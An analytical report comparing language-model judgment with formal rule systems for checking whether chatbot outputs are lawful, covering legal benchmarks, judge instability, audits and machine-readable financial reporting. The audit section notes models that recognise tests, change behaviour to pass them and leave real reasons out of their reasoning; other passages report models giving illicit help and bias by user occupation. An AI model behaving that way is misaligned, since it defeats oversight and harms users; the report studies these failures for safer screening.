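Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, offer some of the best evidence that a model can judge reliably. They turned Chinese and American court judgments into 5,747 requests for help with crimes, put them to ten models, and had GPT-4o grade the responses on three points:

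- Safety: did the response avoid helping?
- Responsibility: did it warn of the consequences and suggest a lawful alternative?
- Credibility: did it name the right kind of crime?

Two experts labelled 600 of the responses. GPT-4o's grades matched theirs in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the country and the question.

For all of these questions, GPT-4o had to compare a response with an answer key, not judge whether something was legal. The requests were illicit by design, the safety prompt named the crime involved, and the credibility prompt included the correct charge.

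The same model did much worse when it had to respond to the requests itself. It gave some help with about 43% of them, and it named the right kind of crime in only 7% of its responses in the Chinese setting and 15% in the American one. It hadn't been asked to name the crime, so the low rates don't prove that it couldn't. But a screener that judges legality directly has to identify the relevant offence on its own before it can apply it.

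The written part of the Polish exam comes closer to that task. Candidates had two hours to draft a judgment on an appeal, and needed 50 of 100 points to pass. Karp and colleagues had the official examining committee grade the models' judgments, and then had GPT-4o grade them with the same criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt:

| Author of the judgment | Committee | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
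| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

All three models failed. The committee gave each of them zero points for its use of legal provisions, partly because they cited irrelevant or nonexistent articles, whereas GPT-4o gave each of them 28 out of 30. GPT-4o also scored Bielik's judgment, which the committee considered a rough draft, almost as highly as the other two.

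The committee members may have been harsher because they knew AI had written the judgments, but that can't explain the invented articles, which anybody can look up. More worryingly, the judgments impressed the committee at first, and their faults became clear only on closer reading. A reviewer with a few seconds for each escalated output might miss those faults.

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the results for GPT-5.6 suggest that current models would do considerably better. It is harder to say how much current models still overrate polished but wrong legal text, because measuring this requires experts to grade the same texts independently.

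The Polish models did very well at a more modest task. Before the Chamber considers the merits of an appeal, it checks formal requirements, such as whether the appellant paid the right fee. With the relevant rules in the prompt, GPT-4.1 answered the yes-or-no questions correctly 98.6% of the time on average over 101 cases, though some questions were easy to get right by default because only 4% of the appeals were late. It also extracted the dates and time limits, from which a program calculated the deadline for appealing. The researchers got their best results where the model found facts and ordinary code applied the rule.

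### Whether the verdict stays the same

If the same worksheet fails a legality check on Monday and passes on Tuesday, the user has reason to complain, even if one of the verdicts was right. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win in 500 hard legal questions drawn from real cases. The models sometimes changed their answers to the identical question, even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

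Newer models still vary in their judgments from run to run, at least outside law. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), an experiment on persuasion, GPT-5.5 gave the same judgment in all three runs for 89.8% of items, and MiniMax-M2.5 did so for 58.5%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language model graded 82 items twice and gave 71 of them the same grade both times.

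In the same experiment, Jev, a specialised model that returns a probability with each verdict, gave differing verdicts over five runs on only about 3% of graded chemistry answers. Those answers all had an average probability close to one half. If legal verdicts vary in the same way, a provider can run a check several times and escalate any output whose verdict changes.

A model's verdict can also change when the question is reworded. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models as judges on 880 items and compared how often each model agreed with itself when the prompt was repeated and when it was reworded. Rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, though by less than six percentage points on three of them. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found the same weakness when models were asked for the ordinary meaning of a word, which judges in court want to know. Reversing the order of the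 answers or adding a negation changed some of the models' verdicts. The paper warns of "prompt shopping", in which a lawyer tries different wordings until the model gives the desired answer.

A provider can prevent prompt shopping by fixing one prompt for all outputs, but the wording it chooses may still be wrong. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that a judge can become more stable under repetition while becoming less stable under rewording, or the reverse. A screener could therefore return "lawful" a hundred times in a row for the same output, then "unlawful" a hundred times after an editor changes one sentence of its instructions.

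Taking a majority vote helps only if the model is usually right. Suppose it returns the correct verdict on an output with probability p each time, independently. The majority of three runs is then correct with probability

3p² − 2p³

If a model judges a case correctly with probability p, the majority of three independent judgments is correct 97% of the time for p = 0.9, but only 35% for p = 0.4. Voting therefore lowers accuracy on cases the model usually gets wrong. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), which uses GPT-5-nano to assess copyright infringement under EU law, acknowledges this limit. The model applied the study's criteria consistently, but nobody compared its scores with those of lawyers or courts.

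Defenders of direct judgment can fairly reply that people are inconsistent too. *Generative Gap Filling* found much more disagreement among people than among models, even across different model families, settings and prompts. It also cites a well-known study in which judges granted parole less and less often during a session and more often again after a meal break. (Critics have attributed part of that pattern to the order of the cases.)

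Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges, because the models are trained on much the same text and may share a mistake. The models also disagree on some disputed provisions, as Vernie and Grabmair found with the AI Act's rule on inferring race from biometric data.

### Reasons, audits and appeals

A model that judges legality directly usually also explains its verdict. A provider might have a record that the worksheet is lawful because it serves teaching, with a reference to the right paragraph. This explanation may not be what caused the verdict. If the model generates the verdict first, the explanation cannot have influenced it. If the explanation comes first, it can affect the verdict, but so can features of the prompt that the explanation doesn't mention. Kolt and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning often fails to capture why it produced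 an output.

Training can widen this gap. Compliance Reasoner's reward depended only on the verdict and the format, so a bad argument for the right verdict received the same reward as a good one. Wang and colleagues also give an example in which correct legal reasoning had little effect on what a model did. A user planned to treat patients at a roadside stall without a licence and wanted to look convincing. DeepSeek-R1 warned of criminal penalties but then recommended wearing a traditional jacket with a worn collar and making up a teacher.

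Some influences on a model's verdict are unlikely to appear in its explanation. When the researchers added a phrase such as "As a woman" or the name of an occupation to the illicit requests, the models they examined gave more unlawful help to users in less prestigious jobs. The experiment tested responses, not verdicts on legality, but a screener that receives the whole conversation could react to the same cues, and an auditor who reads only its explanations would miss the problem.

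A better audit changes the facts and runs the check again. If the model's explanation cites the worksheet's teaching purpose, the auditor can delete the history questions and leave the swastika. If the verdict is still "lawful", the teaching purpose wasn't what decided it. The auditor can also change a fact that should make no difference, such as the user's job, to see whether the verdict changes. A formal rule makes much of this testing unnecessary because the derivation produces the verdict, but any predicate that a language model answered still needs the same test.

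Hernandez Delgado raises a harder problem for audits. Experiments have shown that capable models can recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it, and that they may leave the real reason for an action out of their written reasoning. Disguising test cases as ordinary traffic reduces the risk that a model will recognise a test, but probably can't remove it.

An explanation can be useful in an appeal even if it didn't cause the verdict. Kolt and colleagues point out that in American administrative law, the legality of an official decision depends on the reasons given for it. A court can reject bad reasons without knowing what the official was thinking. Likewise, a teacher whose worksheet was blocked could show that the stated reason rests on a misreading of the social adequacy clause, and a person could then release the worksheet.

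Future verdicts are harder to correct when a language model judges legality directly than when the law is written as formal rules. If a court rejects the provider's reading of "teaching", a programmer can change the formal rule and list every past output that depended on it. With direct judgment, the provider can add the court's reading to the prompt, but it has to rerun old cases to check that the right verdicts change and the others stay the same. To do this, it needs to keep each output with the prompt, the version of the legal text and the exact version of the model, which a supplier may replace without notice.

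## Formal checking and direct judgment tested on the same cases

Formal rules are easier to audit and correct than a language model's verdict, but that matters little if they produce more wrong answers. Five research teams have tested both methods on the same cases. Three of the teams work for companies that sell formal checkers. The newest models tested date from spring 2026.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

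Amazon sells a guard called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. It looks for answers that misstate a rule, not for outputs that are themselves unlawful. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works with a park's price list:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
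- Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits, each worth $1. Credits cost $0.60 each and come in packs of five.
- Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

Before the guard goes into use, a language model translates the document, passage by passage, into a policy model, which is a list of variables and logical rules. A program merges variables that have the same meaning. The company's experts can then read the rules in simple English, run test cases and make corrections.

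Suppose a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers no. A language model translates the exchange into a premise (a senior, low season, $35.40) and a conclusion (she can't enter). The next safeguard, which Amazon calls redundant translation, has three language models translate the exchange separately and a solver check whether the translations have the same meaning. By default, all three must agree. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) found in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* that such agreement is a useful but imperfect sign of a correct translation.

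If the translations agree, the solver compares them with the policy model and returns one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the policy and the premise |
| Invalid | The conclusion contradicts them |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion may be true or false |
| Impossible | The premise itself contradicts the policy |

The chatbot's "no" is only satisfiable, because the senior can enter if she buys credits. Without credits, she owes $22.50 plus the $10 fee, or $35.75 with tax, and is 35 cents short. Buying 15 credits for $9 shrinks her discount and raises the fee to $38.125, but the credits cover $15 of it. She then spends $9 plus $23.125 in cash, or $35.34 with tax, which she can afford. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both accepted the chatbot's answer as correct.

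### What 99.4% soundness means

An and colleagues tested the guard on ConditionalQA-logic, a set of questions and answers about policy documents. It contains 377 correct answers and 186 faulty ones. They made most of the faulty ones mechanically, for instance by removing a condition or negating a claim. Each system judged every answer three times, which gives 1,689 decisions. Nobody corrected the policy models by hand. The language model judging directly was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last two rows of the table are imaginary guards, added for comparison:

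| Guard | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Faulty answers approved (of 558) | Recall | "Soundness" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, three matching translations | 169 | 10 | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 28.0% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 55.0% | 97.1% |
| Approves nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 1,131 | 558 | 100% | 67.0% |

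Recall is the share of correct answers that a guard approves. The other measure is

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

For Amazon's strict setting, this is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. The denominator includes every answer the guard refused to approve, so a guard that approves nothing gets a perfect score. An and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining improves the score, so they also report recall. They prefer their measure to the share of approvals that are correct because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval.

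Soundness, like overall accuracy, depends on how many answers are faulty. If only 1% were faulty, a guard that approved every answer would meet An and colleagues' target of 99%.

Amazon's strict setting makes fewer wrong approvals than Claude mainly because it makes fewer approvals, 179 to Claude's 671. Keeping a random 179 of Claude's approvals and withdrawing the rest would leave about 13 wrong ones on average, compared with ten for the strict setting, and soundness would be 99.2%. Each answer was tested three times, so a single answer could account for the difference of three. On this dataset, the formal check therefore did little better than withdrawing Claude's approvals at random.

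Correcting the policy model by hand may change this. An and colleagues had people revise the automatically written rules for Ryanair's refund policy, which took several hours. On 62 test statements, recall rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test included only 18 faulty statements, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be around 15%. Nobody ran a language model as a direct judge on the same statements, so it is unclear whether the corrected rules would beat one.

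The Ryanair revision also exposed a problem with exceptions. One generated rule denied refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Another granted refunds to passengers whom the airline had denied boarding. Amazon's guard uses classical logic, so the two rules together imply that nobody covered by the first rule was denied boarding. The solver therefore returned "Impossible" for an ordinary question. In defeasible deontic logic, giving one rule priority over the other would have resolved the conflict.

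Low recall matters less if the chatbot can revise a rejected answer. For the senior at the park, the solver returns one scenario in which she gets in and one in which she doesn't, so the chatbot can add that admission depends on credits. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers judged valid from 9% to 46%. However, the guard that rejected answers also judged the revisions, and each check takes 5 to 15 seconds.

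### Writing a program for every case

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks from American tax law, housing law, immigration appeals and airlines' baggage rules. It compares the two methods on hard sets containing 251 of these tasks. A model either answered directly or wrote a Prolog program containing the relevant rules and facts, which a solver then ran. The table shows results on the hard sets, with worked examples in the Prolog prompts. The scores for baggage fees and tax sums are percentages of correct answers. The other scores average the F1 scores for the two possible answers, and guessing would score about 50.

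| Task (cases) | GPT-5.1 direct | GPT-5.1 Prolog | GPT-5.2 direct | GPT-5.2 Prolog | Claude Sonnet 4.5 direct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 Prolog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baggage fees (80) | 28 | 52 | 30 | 78 | 6 | 86 |
| Housing law (78) | 18 | 47 | 17 | 41 | 32 | 43 |
| Tax sums (35) | 16 | 33 | 21 | 17 | 41 | 22 |
| Yes-or-no tax questions (30) | 54 | 29 | 26 | 24 | 70 | 29 |
| Immigration appeals (28) | 72 | 61 | 58 | 38 | 7 | 63 |

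Baggage fees are well suited to a program because the airline's fee schedule is fixed and the same steps apply to every bag. But the models needed the worked examples to write a good program. Without them, Claude's Prolog score fell from 86% to 6%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 78% to 3%.

A typical yes-or-no tax question asks whether Alice's exemption for 2015 under section 151(a) equals $4,000. A model that answers directly can go straight to that section, but a program must contain every rule and fact the answer depends on, and an error in any of them can reverse the result. Dou and colleagues examined the questions that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. When the models were given worked examples, 55% of these errors came from the wrong rule and 45% from wrong facts about the case.

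Immigration appeals depend on how officials weigh evidence, which is hard to reduce to yes-or-no conditions. In the same analysis, 42% of the errors on appeals were plain programming mistakes. A program that doesn't run counts as a wrong answer, so using Prolog adds a way to fail. Claude's direct score of 7 is an exception to the pattern. It is so far below what guessing would score that unusable answers, which also count as wrong, may well be the cause.

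In housing law, Prolog raised the scores of all three models, but only to about the level of guessing. More than 90% of the remaining errors came from applying the wrong rule.

The hard sets are small, so the intervals are wide. On the yes-or-no tax questions, Claude's 95% interval is 53 to 86 for direct answers and 14 to 46 for Prolog, a clear difference. For GPT-5.1 on immigration appeals, the intervals are 55 to 88 and 43 to 79, which overlap too much to show which method is better.

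The selection of cases also affects the comparison in both directions. Dou and colleagues kept a task only if a generated Prolog program had reached the official answer within two attempts, which favours Prolog. They then drew the hard sets from tasks on which at least one of six Prolog attempts by o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, which puts Prolog at a disadvantage.

### Letting an agent consult the statute

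A follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), put the statute in a file instead of the prompt. An agent could search the file, read passages as needed and run calculations in Python. With the better of two main agent programs, GPT-5.2's score on the hard tax sums rose from 30% to 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36% to 54%.

Most open-weight models did worse on these sums than when they answered directly. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, fell from 34% to 11%, though the much larger Qwen3.5-397B rose from 53% to 77%. Part of the problem was a ten-minute limit, which open-weight models exceeded in a quarter of their attempts with this agent program.

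The follow-up compares agents with direct answers but not with Prolog, so it doesn't show which kind of program works best. Scores can also depend heavily on the set-up. Without any program, GPT-5.1 answered 28% of the baggage questions correctly in the first experiment and 86% in the second, while GPT-5.2 fell from 30% to 3%. Both changes are larger than many of the differences between direct answers and Prolog, so it is risky to rank the methods on the first experiment alone.

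### Nested exceptions and changing models

Aethis, a company that sells software for deciding whether people meet legal requirements, tested rules with exceptions to exceptions. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, invented a statute on spacecraft crews for this purpose. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, but not for orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 hours is always exempt. As a formula:

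requirement_met ← (hours_500 ∧ licence) ∨ (age_60 ∧ ¬orbital) ∨ hours_1000

A 59-year-old woman with 1,000 hours and no licence meets the requirement because the last condition is true. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected her every time. It got 61 of 68 scenarios right, and when the researchers ran the seven failures ten times each, all 70 answers were wrong. GPT-5.4 got all 68 right.

Six weeks later, the researchers ran the same prompts under the same model names. Claude Opus 4.6 now got 67 scenarios right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. On an insurance policy with even deeper exceptions, GPT-5.4 failed two of 58 scenarios in March and none in April. Nobody had announced a new version of any of these models. A provider that tests a screener in March therefore can't assume it is running the same screener in April.

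Simpson and colleagues also tried to fix Claude Opus 4.6's mistakes with a prompt that told it to consider each exemption independently. Wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but the model went from accepting no ineligible applicants to accepting 20, including one with 499 flight hours. Overall accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. This suggests that a prompt shouldn't be judged only by the errors it was meant to fix, though the researchers tested just one such prompt.

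The gap between the methods is small for the best models. On 20 new insurance scenarios that the researchers designed to be difficult, GPT-5.4 got all 20 right at low reasoning effort and 19 at its default setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Claude Opus 4.7 got 18. The researchers had reported that GPT-5.4 got only seven of 11 scenarios right at low effort, but withdrew this claim when the model got all 11 right in a repeat test.

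### Agreement with the rules and agreement with the law

Aethis's software got all 225 main scenarios right. That result was close to guaranteed, because Simpson and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the formal rules that the software runs. It shows that the software applies its rules as written, but not that the rules match the law.

Suppose the invented statute was meant to exempt experienced pilots only if they were 60 or older, and the programmer overlooked this. The software would be wrong about every younger pilot relying on the exemption but still score 100%, while a language model that applied the statute correctly would lose marks. Such an error is a real possibility in the insurance scenarios, because a non-lawyer wrote them and their expected answers, and no insurance specialist has checked either.

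LegalBench offers a fairer test, since other people wrote its tasks and answers. Simpson and colleagues used nine of its tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts and the solver applied the rule, while in the comparison each model answered on its own:

| Tasks | Cases | Sonnet 4.6 with solver | Sonnet 4.6 alone | Opus 4.7 alone | GPT-5.4 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three that the researchers chose | 99 | 97% | 76% | 89% | 90% |
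| Six picked at random | 850 | 95% | 94% | 93% | 60% |

The three chosen tasks have rules with several parts, which suits a solver. One task concerns hearsay, which in American law is an out-of-court statement offered as evidence that its content is true. The researchers had also seen all the test cases for these tasks while tuning their system.

On the six random tasks, which mostly involve classifying a single clause or post, the solver's advantage over the two Claude models was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 scored low largely because of the prompt. On one task, it answered "yes" in 304 of 308 cases. When the researchers removed the worked examples from the prompt, its accuracy on that task rose from 54% to 93%, compared with 97% for the solver.

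### Real regulations as code

LegalBench's tasks are narrow, but a company's compliance can depend on dozens of articles of law. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to turn the EU's AI Act, the GDPR and South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act into code. The code checks whether each provision applies and whether the company has complied with it. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers the factual questions about who acted, what they did, when and where.

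In one Korean case, an agency passed 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but did not publish the details until October 2021. The law requires that people be able to look up such details at any time. A language model judging the case directly found no violation because the agency had disclosed the details. The code included a separate check of the date, so it detected the 16-month gap.

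The table compares the code with Qwen2.5-7B judging directly. The shares of correct flags follow from the recall and F1 scores that Kim and colleagues report:

| Law | Violations caught, direct | Violations caught, code | Flags that were correct, direct | Flags that were correct, code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 96% | 85% | 30% | 98% |
| GDPR | 73% | 75% | 31% | 52% |
| Korean privacy law | 88% | 80% | 18% | 42% |

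As in von Cossel's experiment on German hate speech law, the logic removed many false alarms but also missed more violations for two of the three laws. One reason for the misses may be that the code reports no violation when a condition is unproven, so missing facts lead to false approvals.

Most of the improvement seems to come from raising a weak model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues compared the code with stronger models judging directly on two LegalBench tasks, one on telemarketing and one on tax law. The code scored 92.0% and 82.7%, only 1.3 and 1.4 points above the best GPT-5 model on each task. Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 45% and 40%. A provider could therefore have a large model write the code once, then use it with a small model to get the large model's accuracy.

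Kim and colleagues had another language model review the code in several rounds. Results improved for about ten rounds and then got worse, by 16 points on Korean law after 14 rounds. They point out that this review checks whether the code is well formed but can't certify that it preserves the statute's meaning.

### Contracts with many branches

*Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (Sójka and Kowalczyk, 2026), a study of commercial contracts, reports the largest advantage for formal rules. Both researchers work for Delos AI, which sells a system of this kind. A language model translates each contract once into a program, structured as a graph of conditions and formulas, and legal engineers review it. For each invoice or claim, the small model GPT-5 mini then selects the relevant clause and passes the facts to the program.

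They tested it on 400 artificial events under four real contracts. The other models had to read the whole contract each time. The second column counts the branches and price brackets in each contract:

| Contract | Branches | Compiled rules | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy supply | 1 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 91% |
| Municipal services | 3 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
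| Health cover | 5 | 100% | 91% | 73% | 69% |
| Freight | 76 | 98% | 46% | 45% | 30% |

The language models rarely made arithmetic mistakes. In 71% of their errors, they applied the wrong condition or value, for instance by charging one weight class at the rate for another. The compiled system made two errors, both because of GPT-5 mini, which chose the wrong clause in one case and left out facts in the other.

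These results are better evidence than Aethis's perfect score, because lawyers interpreted the contracts and the expected answers were programmed separately from the rules under test. However, the comparison is between rules that people had reviewed and models working alone. Sójka and Kowalczyk concede that a model given only the relevant clauses would be a stronger baseline, though they doubt this would help much with the freight contract. A model that could run its own calculations, as in the follow-up to DeonticBench, might also do better.

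The events contained clean data, such as a shipment's weight, and the system can't handle vague terms like "reasonable care". But it used about a tenth of the tokens that GPT-5.2 used with reasoning, and on the freight contract it took 27 seconds per event, compared with about 164 for the slower models.

### When violations are rare

In most of these tests, a large share of the cases were violations or wrong answers. In a chatbot's ordinary traffic, unlawful outputs are probably much rarer, so an even larger share of blocks can be mistaken than in the earlier example with the swastika worksheets. Suppose a chatbot produces a million outputs, of which 0.1% are unlawful. A guard catches 95% of the unlawful outputs and wrongly blocks 2% of the lawful ones:

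| | Unlawful | Lawful | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Passed | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |

The guard blocks 20,930 outputs, but only 950 of those blocks (about 4.5%) are correct. It still classifies 98% of all outputs correctly, and its soundness by Amazon's definition is 99.995%.

At least half of the guard's blocks would be right only if it wrongly blocked no more than about 0.1% of lawful outputs. None of the five teams ran a test that could establish a rate that low. Even if the guard made no mistakes, a team would need to test it on about 3,000 lawful cases to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

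If the rates from ConditionalQA-logic applied to these million outputs, Amazon's strict setting would approve 18 of the 1,000 bad ones and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would approve 88. But the strict setting would also hold back about 850,000 good outputs, compared with 450,000 for Claude. For each wrong approval it prevented, it would hold back about 5,700 more good outputs, which the chatbot would have to revise or a person would have to review.

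A provider could send only the blocked outputs to a second guard. If that guard had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 69% of the remaining blocks would be correct, but the number of unlawful outputs that pass would rise from 50 to about 98.

The LegalBench results suggest that using a formal check for one stage and direct judgment for the other does not guarantee independent mistakes. Aethis's system was wrong on 49 of the 949 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 on 70. Both were wrong on 36 cases, compared with about four expected if their errors were independent. Some of the 36 shared errors may be due to faulty reference answers, and others may come from cases that are hard for any method that starts with a language model reading the text.

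### Which tasks suit which method

The five comparisons favour different methods for different kinds of task:

| Feature of the task | Better method | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many branches, rates or thresholds | Formal rules | Freight contract, baggage fees |
| Several conditions that must all hold | Formal rules, by a smaller margin with strong models | Hearsay and the other chosen LegalBench tasks |
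| A small model has to do the reading | Formal rules | Code-as-Auditor |
| One simple rule or classification | Little difference | Energy contract, random LegalBench tasks |
| A single question about a long statute | Often direct judgment | Yes-or-no tax questions |
| Weighing evidence | Perhaps direct judgment | Immigration appeals |

How a team produces its rules seems to matter as much as the task. In DeonticBench, a model wrote a new program for every case, and nobody checked it before it ran. For the contracts, a model wrote the rules once and people reviewed them, so the work of checking was spread over many cases. A provider that screens millions of outputs under the same few statutes can reuse reviewed rules in the same way, but one that has to answer a single question about an unfamiliar statute is in the DeonticBench situation.

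None of the teams tested whether a chatbot's own output breaks a statute. If their results carry over, a solver should be much more useful for the online shop's agent than for the swastika on the history worksheet. The agent can look up the age of each invoice. For the worksheet, a strong language model can combine the four conditions of section 86a without a solver.

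## Machine-readable rules in financial reporting and government

Companies and governments already run programs that apply legal rules every day. Most work on structured data, such as the age of an invoice, and hardly any work on text such as a history worksheet. They are still the best evidence on whether formal rules work outside experiments at a cost someone is willing to pay.

### Shared code for reporting derivatives

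Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began requiring firms to report their derivatives trades to trade repositories, databases that supervisors can search. Each regulator has its own rules about which details to report and in what form. A bank that reported in London, Singapore and Toronto had to interpret and program each set of rules separately, and so did its competitors.

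In November 2022, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body with over 1,000 member institutions, released Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR), free-to-use code intended to do this work once for everybody. ISDA (2022) describes the code as readable by people and executable by machines.

DRR is built on a shared vocabulary, the Common Domain Model, which has one standard description for each product, trade and event. Suppose two banks agree on a €50 million swap. One bank's system stores that amount as "principal" and the other's as "notional". Each bank has to link its field to the matching entry in the Common Domain Model only once, because the shared code for the EU report and the code for the Singapore report both read that entry. The shared vocabulary avoids the inconsistent names that spoiled the machine-written telecommunications rules.

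Industry working groups agree on what each reporting rule means, and programmers turn that interpretation into code. More than 20 institutions contribute, including banks, asset managers and trade repositories. A firm can generate its reports with the code, or keep its own system and compare its output with the code's. Any difference points to a mistake or a different interpretation of the rule.

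By November 2025, DRR covered eight sets of rules, from the United States, the EU, the UK, Japan, Australia, Singapore, Canada and Hong Kong. ISDA (2025), in *Industry Perspectives on the ISDA DRR*, gives these figures:

| Result | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Four firms using DRR, 15 running trials | ISDA's count |
| 100% of reports accepted under Singapore's rules | One bank, when it went live |
| 98.2% of reports accepted under the EU's rules | Another bank |
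| 12 to 21 months for a full implementation | Firms' accounts |
| Under three months to add a jurisdiction | Firms' accounts |
| 92% of existing code reused for Canada's rules | One firm |
| Ongoing costs up to 50% lower | Some of the firms |

ISDA, which promotes DRR, produced the study with the consultancy Capgemini from interviews with firms that had adopted the code. This would exclude any firm that tried DRR and gave up. The savings also required considerable effort up front. One firm put its initial cost at 30% of its budget for implementing the EU's 2024 reporting rules, and all the firms still needed their own systems to send the reports.

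### What acceptance by a repository proves

Unlike the expected savings, the acceptance rates are measurements, but of something narrower than legal accuracy. A repository can check whether a report has the right format, contains the required fields and is consistent with itself. It does not have the contract, so if a bank links the wrong field and reports the €50 million swap as €5 million, the repository may well accept it.

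Where both parties have to report, comparing their reports can expose that mistake. But it won't expose an error in the shared code, because two banks using it will make the same error and their reports will match.

The rates also leave out trades that a firm should have reported and didn't, since a repository can't reject a report it never receives. DRR does not decide whether a trade is reportable, so all the firms ISDA interviewed had to write their own rules on which companies, products and jurisdictions are covered. ISDA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR)*, a list of announcements, includes an autumn 2026 request for proposals for a tool that handles eligibility. Selecting the applicable law was thus a separate problem even for banks, which know far more about their customers than a chatbot does about its users.

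ISDA says the acceptance rates were notably higher than in earlier projects but does not give the earlier rates. An acceptance rate of 98.2% still means 18,000 rejected reports per million.

ISDA also expects a shared reading of the rules to reduce the risk of fines. This is plausible but not certain, because an industry committee can't bind a regulator or a court. If the committee misreads a rule, every firm that relies on the code will misreport at the same time. Adopters' compliance staff therefore review the committee's interpretations and note where their own differ.

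### Adoption in 2026

More firms took up DRR in 2026. In March, ISDA (2026) announced that LSEG, the London Stock Exchange's parent company, had built the code into TradeAgent, its platform for processing trades. The French investment bank Natixis CIB followed in April, according to ISDA (2026), and the financial news service Mondo Visione carried a statement that the bank had adopted DRR "into production". That makes at least five firms, if the original four still use it. In May, ISDA's chief executive, O'Malia (2026), said in *A Financial Markets Revolution* that adoption was rising but gave no number.

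ISDA plans for DRR to cover 14 sets of rules in nine jurisdictions. The additions include EU and UK transaction reporting rules, and the American clearing company DTCC plans to use DRR for them in its own service, according to Finadium's *ISDA to extend DRR to MiFID/MiFIR via DTCC's trade repository*.

Official bodies are also getting involved, which could improve the code's legal accuracy more than another bank's involvement would. The Ontario Securities Commission is reviewing the code for Canada's current technical manual and working with ISDA to code the next revision, according to ISDA's website. They aim to finish in time for user tests that should begin in April 2027. In South Africa, Strate, the only licensed trade repository for the country's planned reporting regime, will publish the rules as DRR code before anyone has to report. A regulator that reviews the code can point out a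 misreading before firms rely on it, though a court could still interpret the rules differently from both the regulator and the code.

O'Malia also announced an AI agent that will review new reporting requirements and help turn them into code, a commercial use of autoformalization. Another AI tool, which ISDA described in March, uses working group minutes to link coding decisions to the rules behind them. Srinivasan (2026) reports in *ISDA launches AI-driven DRR traceability tool* that it launched in October. A bank that disagrees with a reported value can use the tool to find out when and why the working group chose that reading of the rule.

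Firms can use shared code to agree on how to read an unclear requirement, but only the authorities can change it. Clancy (2025) reports in *Derivatives industry blasts EU reporting framework* that firms at an event held by the EU's markets regulator complained about duplicate and ambiguous rules.

### What the UK pilots concluded about cost

Britain's regulators explored a more ambitious design, in which the regulator publishes its own reporting rules as code. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England ran two pilots with seven banks in 2018 and 2019, according to the FCA's *Digital regulatory reporting*. The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment*, published in January 2020, presents the project team's findings, not the official view of either regulator.

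The team estimated that large mortgage lenders already spent an average of about £1.15 million a year on staff for mortgage reporting. Only about 15% of this went on interpreting the rules, while two thirds went on preparing the data and producing the reports. Publishing the law as code therefore addresses only part of the cost, and the team expected data preparation to become slightly more expensive.

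They then modelled a system in which a central body maintains the shared standards and generates the reports. Each large lender's own costs would fall by a third, from £1.14 million to £760,000 a year. But its share of the central body would cost £361,000, which leaves a saving of about 2%. The result depends heavily on how the regulators introduce the system:

| Scenario for one large lender | Pays for itself in | Net result after ten years |
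| --- | --- | --- |
| Mortgage reporting only | not within ten years | −£457,000 |
| Mortgages, reusing existing standards | year 3 | +£3.6 million |
| Mortgages, with a £3 million rule change soon after | year 4 | +£661,000 |
| Mortgages and two similar areas of reporting | year 7 | +£8.7 million |

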